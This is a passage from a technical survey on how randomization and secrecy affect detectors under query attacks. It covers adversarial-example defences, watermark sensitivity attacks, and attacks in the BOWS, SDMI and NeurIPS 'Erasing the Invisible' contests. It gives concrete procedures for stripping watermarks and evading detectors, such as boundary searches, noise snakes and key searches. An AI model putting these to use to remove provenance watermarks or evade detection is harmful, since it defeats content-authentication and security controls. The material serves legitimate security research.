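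The benefit of averaging varied in those experiments. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, Qin and colleagues gave each attack 10,000 queries and let it submit each image once, five times or ten times. The Square attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It failed on 30.1% of images without averaging, 16.2% with five repeats and 12.1% with ten. An attack called NES, which estimates the slope, gained much less, with its failure rate falling from 48.4% to 44.3%. On ImageNet, averaging made NES slightly worse because the repeats left it fewer steps within the same budget.

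Qin and colleagues tested versions of a larger CIFAR-10 classifier against seven attacks, which they tuned and allowed to average. An attacker will choose whichever method works best, so the table shows the failure rate of the most successful attack on each version.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Failure rate of the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.6% | 0% |
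| Noise on each query | 93.6% | 5% |
| Extra training on noisy images | 91.7% | 3% |
| Extra training and larger noise on each query | 92.4% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 48% |
| Adversarial training and larger noise on each query | 87.4% | 73% |

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples. Noise alone barely helped the undefended classifier, but it improved the robustness of an already robust one by 25 percentage points and lowered its ordinary accuracy by about two points. This is partly because classifiers with either kind of extra training tolerate more noise, so the operator can add more.

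In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) retested input noise with a tighter budget of 1,000 queries per image. Adding noise of size 0.01 to the inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier cut the success rate of one version of the Bandit attack, which estimates slopes, from 82.7% to 11.6%. The Square attack's success rate fell only from 99.4% to 80.5%, and an attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded slightly more often with the noise than without it.

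Javeri and colleagues conclude that randomness can't stop a determined attacker who averages the answers or makes more queries. They propose altering the scores deterministically instead, to steer the attacker in a misleading direction. Their method never changes which class has the highest score, so it offers no protection when the attacker sees only a verdict. Noise added to the input can change the verdict, so it is one of the few defences in this group that an operator could apply to a yes-or-no detector.

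### Randomized watermark detectors

Venkatesan and Jakubowski worked on a problem closer to the yes-or-no case, using a spread-spectrum watermark, which adds small secret values to the frequency components of a picture. An attacker can discover the signs of these values.

1. Start from a blank picture and choose k frequency components.
2. Set each of them to a large positive or negative value, and submit the result.
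3. Try all 2^k combinations of signs. The detector responds most strongly when every sign matches the secret pattern.
4. Repeat with other components, then estimate the sizes of the secret values by trial and error and subtract the watermark.

This is easy when k is 2 or 3 and the detector reports how strong the match is. To prevent it, Venkatesan and Jakubowski have the detector choose many random subsets of the components, compute a correlation for each subset, and use the median. Their experiments used 500 subsets, each containing 1.25% of the watermarked components. When the attacker had guessed ten signs correctly, the average correlation indicated a watermark but the median stayed close to zero.

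If each component has a 1.25% chance of being in a subset, the chance that a subset contains at least one of the ten altered components is 1 − 0.9875^10, or about 12%. The other 88% of subsets give the same result as a blank picture, and so does the median. More than half of the subsets are affected only when the attacker alters about 56 components. This agrees reasonably well with the experiments, in which the attack brought the median to the threshold with 32 correct signs and succeeded completely with 64 to 128. Guessing 32 signs at once can require 2^32 queries, which would take more than 13 years with the delay of a tenth of a second per query that Venkatesan and Jakubowski suggest.

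They conclude that randomization is necessary to defend against such attacks. However, much of this protection comes from the median, which would ignore ten extreme values even if the operator had drawn the subsets once and kept them. Redrawing them also prevents the attacker from gradually learning which components belong to which subset. The calculation covers only attacks that start from a blank picture and guess many signs together. A boundary search starts from a picture that the detector only just flags, where much smaller changes affect the verdict.

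Later work on these watermarks was less favourable to randomization. In *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness against sensitivity analysis attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2006) treated resistance to queries as something an operator gains by accepting less reliable detection. In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2007) presented an attack that succeeded against randomized detectors, and concluded that spread-spectrum watermarks were still insecure.

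Their 2009 paper, *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, gives a framework for designing detectors with an exponentially large number of possible random choices and a controlled loss of reliability. An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing such a detector's current state, but can still average its answers, because the formula for n contains only the lean and the tolerable error. An attacker who averages enough answers is in effect querying a deterministic detector that flags an input whenever the randomized detector would flag it more than half the time.

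El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, measure vulnerability by how accurately an attacker could estimate the watermark from the detector's answers. They use Fisher information, which sets a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. Information from independent queries adds up, so this limit is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Noise makes each query less informative, but an attacker can compensate by making more queries.

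### Choosing among several tests

An operator with several tests can hide which one is in use at any moment. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with a spam filter made of three small decision trees that each check a few features, such as the frequency of dollar signs or the number of capital letters. If the filter uses only the first tree, a spammer can get a certain message through by using fewer dollar signs. If all three trees vote, the spammer has to change two features. If the filter picks two trees at random and passes a message only when both approve it, the spammer has to change three.

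Part of that last improvement comes from the stricter rule that all three trees, instead of a majority, must approve the message. A non-random filter that always required all three to approve would be at least as hard to evade, but it would also block more legitimate messages.

Random choice helps only if the tests differ in what they measure. Yang and Chen trained a standard random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on a spam data set with 57 features. Nine features appeared in at least 80 of its 100 trees, and 22 appeared in at least half. A spammer who changes the most common features can therefore fool many trees at once, whichever ones the filter picks. To counter this, Yang and Chen penalize vulnerable features during training so that the trees depend on a wider range of features.

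The main theoretical result comes from Vorobeychik and Li in 2014. As Sethi and colleagues describe it, the best strategy is to choose among the classifiers with equal probability against a targeted attack, but not to randomize against an indiscriminate one. A targeted attacker wants to get a particular message through with few changes, and doesn't know which classifier to tailor it to. An indiscriminate attacker will accept anything that passes. Yang and Chen describe the result a little differently. In their account, the operator should either choose uniformly or always use the most accurate classifier, depending on how much accuracy matters compared with robustness.

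Sethi and colleagues also object that a detector can be harder to evade but leave the operator worse off after an evasion. Suppose inputs have ten possible features, and legitimate inputs have all ten while malicious ones have none. A filter that checks a single feature passes half of all random inputs, and an input that passes has only a 1 in 512 chance of having all ten features. A filter that picks five features at random and requires all of them passes only 1 in 32 random inputs, but an input that passes has a 1 in 32 chance of having all ten. An input with all ten looks exactly like a legitimate one, so the operator can't retrain the filter to catch it. This example assumes random guessing, but the same concern applies to any defence that pushes attackers to imitate legitimate inputs more closely.

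### Asking until the answer changes

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that machine-learning defences should avoid randomness whenever possible. One of their objections is that an attacker can submit the same input until the classifier gets it wrong, without searching for a boundary. They call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

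If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability p and draws fresh randomness for each query, the chance that it labels that input correctly N times in a row is p^N. For p = 0.95 and N = 50, this is about 8%. If the operator instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them for every query, the input gets the same label every time, so the chance that all 50 labels are correct is 95%.

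The size of the difference depends on which inputs have uncertain verdicts. A classifier that is right 95% of the time overall might be always right on 95% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, in which case repeating a query would not help the attacker. Repetition helps only with inputs whose p is strictly between 0 and 1. Adversarial examples are likely to be among these because attackers place them close to the boundary.

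Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise to several copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the attacker made more tries, the randomized version became less robust than a version with fixed noise at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies used in the original defence.

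Larger votes reduce the problem, but they also do some of the attacker's averaging. If a single draw flags an input 95% of the time, a majority vote of five fresh draws flags it 99.9% of the time, and the chance of catching it on all 50 tries rises from 8% to 94%. For an input near the boundary, the same vote raises the chance of a flag from 55% to 59%, so the attacker needs only about 270 repeats, instead of 920, to detect that the detector flags the input more often than not. Qin and colleagues also say that majority votes help the attacker estimate slopes more accurately.

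Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who knows everything about a defence. They made deterministic versions of three randomized defences by resetting the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, before every prediction. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among predictions on noisy copies of an input, was equally robust in both versions once the vote included about five copies. For a defence that cleans up pictures with an energy-based model, the two versions were nearly identical in robustness.

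The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise along with any adversarial changes. The original version kept 88% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed and 83% with two alternating seeds, and it matched the original with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise, a step that is deterministic.

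The loss of 21 points with a single seed is still substantial. It could mean that randomness protects DiffPure, or that the attack had trouble because the noise kept changing between its steps. Two or three noise patterns recover nearly all of the difference, which fits the second explanation fairly well, since an attacker could easily optimize against three known patterns at once. The percentages also describe only one type of attack as it stood in early 2023, so they don't show how robust DiffPure is today.

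They also object that randomness makes defences difficult to evaluate. If a defence gives consistent answers, an evaluator can check a small slice of the input space point by point and compare the results with an ordinary gradient-based attack. Lucas and colleagues did this for a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All. From a single starting point, the gradient-based attack found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the point-by-point search found 95%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 92% and 98%. The defence had made many weak points harder for the gradient-based attack to find without removing them. Noise can hide weak points in a similar way, and it also interferes with the query-based attacks that evaluators use to uncover them.

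### What a failed attempt costs

Lucas and colleagues say the Nag Factor applies when an attacker can query easily and without risk, and has a lot to gain from success. They accept that randomness makes query-based attacks harder. Qin and colleagues measure success within a fixed budget of queries. The two groups therefore disagree more about how many attempts an attacker can make than about how randomness works.

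Take an input that passes a randomized detector 10% of the time. With 30 free tries, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the first detection ends the attack, the attacker fails 90% of the time. If the operator tolerates two detections and acts on the third, the attacker gets through about 27% of the time. (Account bans and records of past queries are ways of imposing such a limit.)

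The same calculation works with money. If success is worth V to the attacker and each detection costs them C, another try is worthwhile if 0.1V is greater than 0.9C, that is, if C is less than a ninth of V. A spammer who loses a free e-mail account will keep trying, but someone who risks prosecution or the loss of expensive, unreleased malware may not try at all.

If an attacker has reason to limit attempts, a fixed secret draw gives the same protection on the first attempt as a fresh one. The two differ in how much the attacker gains by rehearsing beforehand. Yang and Chen cite evidence that many malware writers upload their programs to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep modifying them until the scanners no longer detect them. Rehearsal works well against a deterministic detector, because a file that passes once will pass every time. If the detector draws fresh randomness,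 the attacker learns from one successful rehearsal only that the file sometimes passes, and would have to rehearse many times to find a file that nearly always does.

Repetition can also work against the attacker. Suppose someone removes most of a watermark from a picture, so that a randomized detector misses it 95% of the time, and then publishes the picture. If 50 people check it independently, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This is the Nag Factor calculation with the roles reversed, and it applies whenever the attacker needs to succeed every time. A single positive result would be weak evidence if false alarms were common, but at a rate of one in a million, 50 checks of an unmarked picture would produce a false alarm only about once in 20,000 cases. Most of the 50 people would still get the wrong answer, and people may not believe the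 positive result if a public checking service gives different answers about the same picture.

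## Contests in which the detector's design was secret

Several contests have invited the public to defeat a detector without telling them how it works. They show how attackers behave when the type of test is secret, including tactics that theorems about queries leave out, such as asking around or searching for patents. The most informative is the first Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS), because its organizers kept the watermark's algorithm secret for three months, then published it and let the contest run for another three.

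### The rules of BOWS

The European research network ECRYPT opened the BOWS contest on 15 December 2005. According to *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006), entrants received three watermarked greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. They had to alter each picture so that the detector no longer found the watermark, while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB. The entrant whose altered pictures had the highest average quality won.

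For pictures with brightness levels from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared change to a pixel. Every extra 10 dB means ten times less squared error. Changing every pixel by 8 levels gives almost exactly 30 dB.

Entrants tested their pictures on a web page, which took about two seconds to report the PSNR and whether the watermark was still there. At first, each internet address was limited to 40 calls a day. The organizers raised this limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 at the end of March. The list of successful entrants stayed empty for the first six weeks, but the 40-call limit applied for part of that time, so secrecy wasn't the only obstacle.

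The PSNR rule made the contest harder than removing a watermark in practice. Westfeld found that rotating each of the three pictures by about half a degree or less removed its watermark. This takes no knowledge of the design and only a few queries to find the smallest angle that works. The rotation barely changes how a picture looks, but it changes nearly every pixel, so the PSNR was between 22.9 and 28.9 dB, too low to qualify. The contest scores therefore show how secrecy affects the amount of damage as measured by PSNR, but not that it prevented anyone from removing the watermark.

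### Identifying the design from ruined pictures

Scott Craver, Idris Atakli and Jun Yu of Binghamton University won the secret phase with an average of 39.22 dB. They worked out the detector's design before making any serious attempt to remove the watermark, as they explained in *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (2007). Their *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007) describes the method at greater length.

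They submitted pictures so badly damaged that a detector should no longer flag them unless the damage had left everything it measured intact. They call a positive verdict on such a picture a severe false positive. One picture still set off the detector at a PSNR of 3.956 dB, a typical error of about 160 brightness levels out of 255. The kind of damage suggested that the detector divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a mixture of 64 frequency patterns and is also used in JPEG compression. Further experiments confirmed that the detector works this way.

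A severe false positive is strong evidence for the design the attacker is testing because it would be very unlikely under any other. A detector that measured something else would treat the ruined picture much like an unmarked one, and unmarked pictures almost never set off a watermark detector. One positive verdict can therefore eliminate nearly every other design on the attacker's list, while a negative verdict eliminates only the one being tested.

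The team then had to find out which of the 64 frequencies carried the watermark. Designers usually choose low and middle frequencies, and Craver and his co-authors guessed that the chosen ones would form a simple shape in an 8 by 8 grid. They blanked out triangular and L-shaped groups of frequencies to find the largest groups they could remove without losing the watermark. This left 12 frequencies per block, or 49,152 numbers per picture, which matched the real design.

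To remove the watermark, they used the following procedure.

1. Sort these 49,152 numbers by size.
2. Starting with the largest, distort them until the detector stops finding the watermark.
3. Go back through the distorted numbers and restore each one, unless this brings the watermark back.

At first they set the numbers to zero, but multiplying them worked better. On one picture, they began by multiplying seven numbers by 3.4, which gave a PSNR of 37.53 dB, and ended by multiplying four numbers by 3.55, which gave 39.67 dB. They were puzzled that changing four numbers out of 49,152 was enough, and suspected that they were exploiting a weakness in the detector.

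The team won without identifying the whole test. The watermarking method, which Miller, Doërr and Cox had published in 2004, reads a hidden message from the 49,152 numbers with an error-correcting code. The team reports finding the transform, the frequencies and the detector's sensitivity to large spikes, but it did not know the code.

Craver and colleagues say that a person can reverse-engineer a detector with dozens of queries, while an automatic method needs hundreds or thousands. They attribute the difference partly to the person's knowledge of which methods and transforms watermark designers commonly use. The strictest limit in BOWS, 40 calls a day, gave little protection against identification because dozens of queries take only a few days. Westfeld independently found the same 12 frequencies by replacing them with neutral grey in pairs, threes and fours. However, the organizers had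 chosen a conventional design from the published literature, and guesses based on convention would have been less useful against an unusual one.

The contest page also made this approach easier than necessary. It calculated the PSNR of every upload but gave a verdict even when the picture was far too damaged to count as an entry. Withholding verdicts below 30 dB would have blocked the severe false positives and hardly hindered ordinary entrants. A public watermark checker usually can't do this because it doesn't have the original picture for comparison. Craver and colleagues say the obvious remedy is to prevent severe false positives, but they don't know how to guarantee this. If a watermark occupies only some features of a picture, an attacker can destroy the other features and the watermark will survive.

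### Noise snakes

Craver and colleagues also developed a method that needs less guesswork. It assumes that the flagged inputs form a cone of angle θ around a secret vector w, like one of the cones in Broken Arrows. The attacker grows what the researchers call a noise snake.

1. Start with an input J that the detector flags.
2. Add a random vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the length of J.
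3. If the detector still flags the result, make it the new J. Otherwise discard the random vector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until J is many times longer than it was at the start.

The snake soon reaches the surface of the cone and grows outwards along it. It ends up being almost entirely noise, yet the detector still flags it.

The attacker grows two snakes independently and scales each to length 1. Every point on the surface of the cone is at an angle θ from w, so if w also has length 1, the snakes are

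X = w cos θ + u sin θ and Y = w cos θ + v sin θ,

where u and v are vectors of length 1 perpendicular to w. With many dimensions, u and v are nearly perpendicular, so u · v is close to zero. Multiplying out then gives X · Y ≈ cos²θ, or

sin²θ = 1 − X · Y.

The detector's threshold is cos θ, so the attacker can calculate it from two snakes. Craver and colleagues tested this on a detector with 500 features and a threshold of 0.5 (θ = 60°). Growing the two snakes for each estimate took 1,016 queries on average.

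The attacker can then estimate the number of features. They add random noise of two strengths to a watermarked input, count how often the detector still flags it at each strength, and look for the number of features that fits both counts. The threshold and the number of features together determine the false-alarm rate, which for this detector is about 2.4 × 10⁻³³, too low to measure by submitting unmarked pictures and waiting for a false alarm.

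An attacker can also learn about the key by averaging several snakes. Each snake has a component of cos θ along w, and the sideways components tend to cancel in the average. If θ is 60 degrees, the average of 12 snakes points about 27 degrees away from w. Growing 12 snakes takes about 6,000 queries at the rate in the experiment.

The method must assume in advance that the detection region is a cone, so it can find a detector's settings but not the type of test. The number of queries it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Against a detector of this kind with the BOWS watermark's 49,152 features, it would need about 100,000 queries for two snakes.

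### What changed when the algorithm became public

The organizers revealed the algorithm on 15 March 2006. Andreas Westfeld won the public phase with a PSNR of 58.07 dB, calculated from the average squared error of his three pictures. That error was about 1/77 of the winning entry's in the secret phase. In his version of the strawberry picture, about 5% of the pixels differ from the original, nearly all by a single brightness level.

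Other attacks on the same pictures suggest that something other than secrecy explains this difference, even though the comparison makes secrecy look very effective. The table compares these attacks, including several that Comesaña and Pérez-González summarize in their paper.

| Attack | What the attacker used | PSNR of the three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Le Guelvouit, Furon and Cayre, secret phase | The design, which they say they learned from people | 35.0, 34.0 and 37.4 dB |
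| Earl, secret phase | Slightly more than 1,500 detector calls | About 38, 35 and 36 dB |
| Craver and colleagues, secret phase | Part of the design, inferred from ruined pictures | 39.2 dB on average |
| Westfeld, public phase | About 100,000 detector calls per picture | 60.7, 57.1 and 57.3 dB |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González, with the key | The published algorithm and the key | 53.5, 56.1 and 56.9 dB |
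| Comesaña and Pérez-González, blind attack | Unlimited calls to a private copy | 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB |

Le Guelvouit, Furon and Cayre knew the design during the secret phase but still did worse than Craver's team, who had to infer part of it. Their best result also depended on finding a previously published version of the third picture. Knowing the design wasn't enough to score near 60 dB. The two attacks that came closest to that score without the key both used a very large number of queries.

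Westfeld's first sensitivity attack produced contradictory answers. He nudged 4,096 of the relevant numbers up and down, and for 308 of them, a change in either direction removed the watermark, which would be impossible with a flat boundary. He thought the decoder was probably making the boundary irregular, as a deliberately randomized detector would. He got past this by finding a few numbers he could change a lot. Changing only three in the strawberry picture gave 42.6 dB, already better than the winning team's version of that picture. He restarted the sensitivity attack from there, reached 49 dB after about 2,500 calls, and passed 60 dB after about 100,000.

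Westfeld believed he could have achieved the same quality without the published algorithm, and that knowing it mainly saves time by ruling out dead ends. This is plausible, since he had found the 12 frequencies by experiment. But his results can't confirm it, because he started the sensitivity attack on 24 March, nine days after the organizers revealed the algorithm.

The Blind Newton attack by Comesaña and Pérez-González, which uses only the detector's verdicts, is better evidence that an attacker doesn't need the design. Its three scores, averaged the same way as Westfeld's, come to 57.1 dB, with about 61 times less squared error than the winning entry in the secret phase. When Comesaña and Pérez-González later removed the attack's changes in the 52 frequencies the watermark doesn't use, the pictures improved by only 0.8 to 1.9 dB. A search that had learned nothing about frequencies would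 have put about four fifths of its changes in those 52, so the attack had mostly found the right frequencies on its own.

However, the attackers could run the blind attack only because they had already found the key, which required the published algorithm. The detector decodes a hidden message and compares it with a secret reference message. They suspected that all three pictures carried the same message under the same key, and confirmed this by submitting each picture to the detectors for the other two. They then downloaded a public implementation of the algorithm and tried different keys, with message lengths of up to 25 bytes, until the three pictures decoded to the same text. After nine days on a shared computer, they found the key 7168 and the five-character message "BOWS*". They could then build their own detector and query it as often as they liked.

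So the blind attack shows what an attacker can do without knowing the design, but it doesn't show that an entrant in the secret phase could have done the same, because at 5,000 queries a day, one pass over all the pixels would have taken two years per picture.

A version with fewer queries would have fitted into the contest. Measuring only 4,096 components of the slope, which was enough for more than 40 dB, takes about 172,000 queries for all three pictures. That is 35 days at 5,000 queries a day, and entrants had 43 days between the start of February and the end of the secret phase. Someone who knew nothing about the design could therefore probably have beaten the winning score from a single internet address. The margin is small, though, and the contest pictures stored brightness in whole levels, which limits how precisely an entrant could have located the boundary.

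At the original 40 calls a day, the same attack would have taken almost 12 years. The call limit was therefore a much bigger obstacle to a blind attack than the secrecy of the design, but it was less of an obstacle to someone who had already learned something about the detector. Westfeld's 2,500 calls, which raised the strawberry from 42.6 to 49 dB, would have taken about nine weeks at 40 a day. Either kind of attacker could go faster by using several internet addresses.

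Keeping the algorithm secret did protect the key, which was far too short. Without the algorithm, Comesaña and Pérez-González couldn't have tested keys on their own computer. But a longer key would have given the same protection after publication. At the speed of their search, a random 40-bit key would have taken about two million years to find on average.

The two phases also differed in ways unrelated to secrecy. Entrants in the public phase had already had three months to study the pictures, and they could make thousands of calls a day from the start. The public phase had no prize, which may have discouraged some of them. The factor of 77 combines all of these effects, and no separate group of entrants spent six months on the pictures without learning the algorithm.

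### Three weeks with secret audio watermarks

Five years before BOWS, a music-industry consortium, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), invited the public to attack four audio watermarks and two other technologies. Entrants had about three weeks, from 15 September to 8 October 2000, and received no documentation of how the watermarks worked. Scott Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that they defeated all four watermarks. Craver later won the secret phase of BOWS.

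For each watermark, SDMI gave entrants an unmarked song, the same song with the watermark, and a second marked song to attack. Entrants could use an online oracle to check whether their altered version of the second song had no detectable watermark and still sounded like the original. Unlike entrants in BOWS, they could also compare the marked and unmarked versions of the first song to look for the watermark without using any queries.

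For one watermark, the team measured how marking had changed the frequencies of the first song and undid the same change in the second. The oracle accepted the result. This attack required little knowledge of the watermark and revealed little about its design. The team then worked out the design from ripples in the frequencies, which revealed pairs of faint echoes with delays that changed about 50 times a second. This allowed them to search for patents, and they found one that described a very similar scheme and probably named the company behind the watermark. The patent added little to what they had worked out, but it confirmed that they were on the right track. They remark that the rule against relying on a secret algorithm must apply doubly when the algorithm is patented.

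The other three watermarks took less analysis. One left short bursts of sound near 1,350 Hz, and the team removed it by filtering out that band or shifting the pitch by about a quarter tone. Another left gaps in the spectrum, which they filled with random values. They defeated the last one by making the timing of the music waver by up to 0.6 milliseconds, a change they had designed to undo a distortion in the echo watermark. They report no analysis of how that last watermark worked.

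The two technologies that weren't watermarks held up better, for reasons that had little to do with their designs. One had a broken oracle that rejected every submission, including samples that SDMI had supplied as correct, so the team couldn't check their analysis. SDMI provided no music for the other, and the team decided not to study it. Craver and colleagues were confident that they could defeat both technologies if they had working versions, and a real pirate could have bought the discs and players.

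Some people disputed whether the attacked songs still sounded good enough. At least the two versions without the 1,350 Hz bursts passed a test that SDMI held with expert listeners after the challenge. The team believed that with more marked music, it could reduce the damage from its other attacks to the level caused by the watermarks themselves.

### BOWS-2 and the limit on calls

The organizers of the second BOWS contest made the limit on detector calls part of the experiment. The contest ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, and used the Broken Arrows watermark, which has countermeasures against sensitivity attacks. Each internet address could initially make 30 calls a day. At that rate, an address could have made about 8,250 calls over the nine months, less than a tenth of the number Westfeld had used on a single picture in the first contest.

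The organizers lifted the limit of 30 calls for the second episode of the contest so that entrants could try sensitivity attacks. Westfeld (2009) describes how he got around the countermeasures in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2*. The designers of Broken Arrows had anticipated his type of attack, but their defences still failed against someone with unlimited queries. This suggests that security in the first episode depended largely on the limit, although an attacker with many addresses could have got around that too.

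### Erasing the Invisible

Erasing the Invisible (2024), a more recent contest at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested secrecy by running two tracks at the same time. It accepted entries from 16 September to 7 November 2024. Entrants in the "black-box" track received watermarked pictures without any information about the watermarks, while those in the "beige-box" track received pictures labeled with the watermarking method. The organizers describe the black-box track as a common situation in industry, where companies keep their watermarking methods confidential.

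In both tracks, entrants submitted a whole folder of altered pictures and received a combined score for removal and quality, according to Erasing the Invisible's *Getting Started* page, so they could not query the detector one picture at a time. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that each track had 300 pictures and that a team could check its score up to five times a day. That allows 265 submissions per track over the 53 days. An entrant could still have learned about a single picture by changing only that one between submissions, but the limit would have ruled out a boundary search like those in BOWS.

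Ding, An and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, count 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, about nine per team. The top five teams in both tracks still removed the watermark from at least 89% of the pictures on average. The table shows the three best teams in each track, with the detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The overall score combines detection and loss of quality, and lower is better.

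| Rank | Method hidden: pictures still flagged | Method hidden: overall score | Method disclosed: pictures still flagged | Method disclosed: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 3.7% | 0.157 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.170 | 5.0% | 0.183 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.197 | 12.7% | 0.256 |

At each rank, the overall score was slightly better in the track where the method was hidden. This doesn't show that secrecy helped the attackers, because the tracks used different sets of pictures and the hidden watermarks may have been easier to remove. Teams could also enter both tracks and apply what they learned in one to the other. Shamshad and colleagues won both.

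In the disclosed track, half of the pictures carried a version of the StegaStamp watermark and the other half a version of the Tree-Ring watermark. For StegaStamp, the team used a public copy of the watermarking program to mark 1,000 pictures twice, with opposite messages, and trained a neural network to turn one version into the other. For Tree-Ring, shifting a picture sideways by seven pixels was enough to defeat the watermark. Both attacks are adaptive, and the team could not have carried out the first without knowing which program to copy.

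In the hidden track, the team sorted the 300 pictures by inspecting them and their frequency spectra. They found border patterns in 49 pictures, circular patterns in the spectra of another 49, and square patterns in the spectra of 100. They treated the first two groups with their StegaStamp method and the third with the seven-pixel shift combined with other processing. These visible traces of the watermarks let the team choose an attack for two thirds of the pictures without querying a detector. An operator who keeps the method secret still has to publish the marked pictures, and limiting queries doesn't stop anyone from studying them.

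The remaining 102 pictures had no visible traces of a watermark. Shamshad and colleagues added noise to each of these and used a diffusion model to reconstruct it. This can weaken many kinds of watermark, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is present. But the team had to guess how much noise would be enough, and chose a setting four times as strong as the one for the pictures with square patterns. Some fine detail disappeared, and this group had the largest perceptual difference from the originals.

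## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Contest entrants who know a detector's design usually also differ from other entrants in other ways, such as how long they have studied the pictures. An experimenter can remove these differences by keeping the detector and inputs the same and varying how much information the attacker has. The resulting change in how often the attack succeeds, how much it damages the input or how many queries it takes shows how much protection the operator got from withholding that information.

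Two problems can spoil the comparison. First, extra information sometimes seems to hurt an attacker, even though the attacker is free to ignore it. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) note in *Beware the Black-Box* that some defences make a classifier's exact slope useless, so that attacks with full access fail while attacks that don't use the slope still work. Such a result shows that the full-access attack was a poor one. Second, experimenters tend to withhold several things at once. If one attacker has the design, the settings and the key, and another sees only verdicts, the gap between them doesn't show how much hiding the design contributed.

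### Four attackers and three watermarks

Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows, the watermark from the BOWS-2 contest, with two recent neural watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark. They marked 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and scaled every watermark to the same strength, a PSNR of 42 dB. Videoseal and TrustMark normally carry a message, which in this experiment was 256 bits for Videoseal and 100 for TrustMark. To turn them into yes-or-no detectors, Gesny and Giboulot treated the decoder's raw outputs as a vector and measured its angle to the vector for the correct message. All three detectors therefore used the same kind of final test, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

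Four attackers then tried to remove the watermarks.

- The attacker with full access follows the exact slope of a neural detector, with a budget of 250 queries. For Broken Arrows, this attacker also gets the key and calculates the best possible attack from a formula.
- The attacker with yes-or-no answers makes 2,000 queries per picture, using a boundary search called CGBA.
- The attacker with a proxy can't reach the detector and consults something else, either a neural network that rates pictures or simply the PSNR.
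- The attacker with no feedback applies a standard process, such as extreme JPEG compression or reconstruction by a neural network, without knowing whether it has worked.

With full access, the attacker could erase the neural watermarks at a PSNR close to 60 dB, a typical change of a quarter of a brightness level per pixel. Erasing Broken Arrows from every picture lowered the PSNR to about 40 dB, or 2.5 levels. With no feedback, all three watermarks survived until the PSNR fell to 30 dB or below. The neural watermarks therefore rely far more on secrecy. Withholding everything lowered the attacker's PSNR by at least 30 dB against them, a factor of 1,000 in squared error, but could have lowered it by as little as 10 dB against Broken Arrows, a factor of 10.

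The attacker with 2,000 queries per picture also found the neural watermarks much easier to defeat. To succeed on every picture, it had to do nearly 15 dB more damage against the old design than against the neural ones, or about 30 times the squared error. This attacker had the same information about each detector, so the gap must come from the detectors themselves or from how well the attack suited them.

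The damage an attacker does to a picture is the distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary, plus any extra distance from not finding that point. Knowing more about the detector reduces only the extra distance. For Broken Arrows, the nearest point is about 40 dB away, so even an attacker who knows everything has to change the picture slightly more than the watermark did. A neural detector learns from a finite set of pictures, and its boundary has many blind spots, where a tiny change in the right direction changes the detector's decision. Gesny and Giboulot suspect that this geometry also helps an attacker who can't see the boundary. After ten queries, the attack had already found closer boundary points for Videoseal than for Broken Arrows, and an attack that starts badly improves slowly.

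Gesny and Giboulot were surprised that the query attack did so badly against Broken Arrows, whose boundary is close to flat, as CGBA assumes. The attack's choice of frequencies may be part of the reason. To save queries, it changed only the lowest 1.25% of frequencies, about 13,000 out of just over a million. This works well if the detector responds to low frequencies, but Gesny and Giboulot say that Broken Arrows puts its signal in the middle bands of the wavelet transform. With three levels of decomposition, the lowest of those bands starts at roughly an eighth of the highest frequency. If the 1.25% form a square in the corner of the frequency grid, they reach only about a ninth of the highest frequency. The bands overlap somewhat, so the attack could still make progress, but most of the frequencies it changed may have carried little of the signal. An attacker who knew the type of test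 would have chosen other frequencies. Repeating the attack with the middle bands would show how much of the 15 dB comes from geometry.

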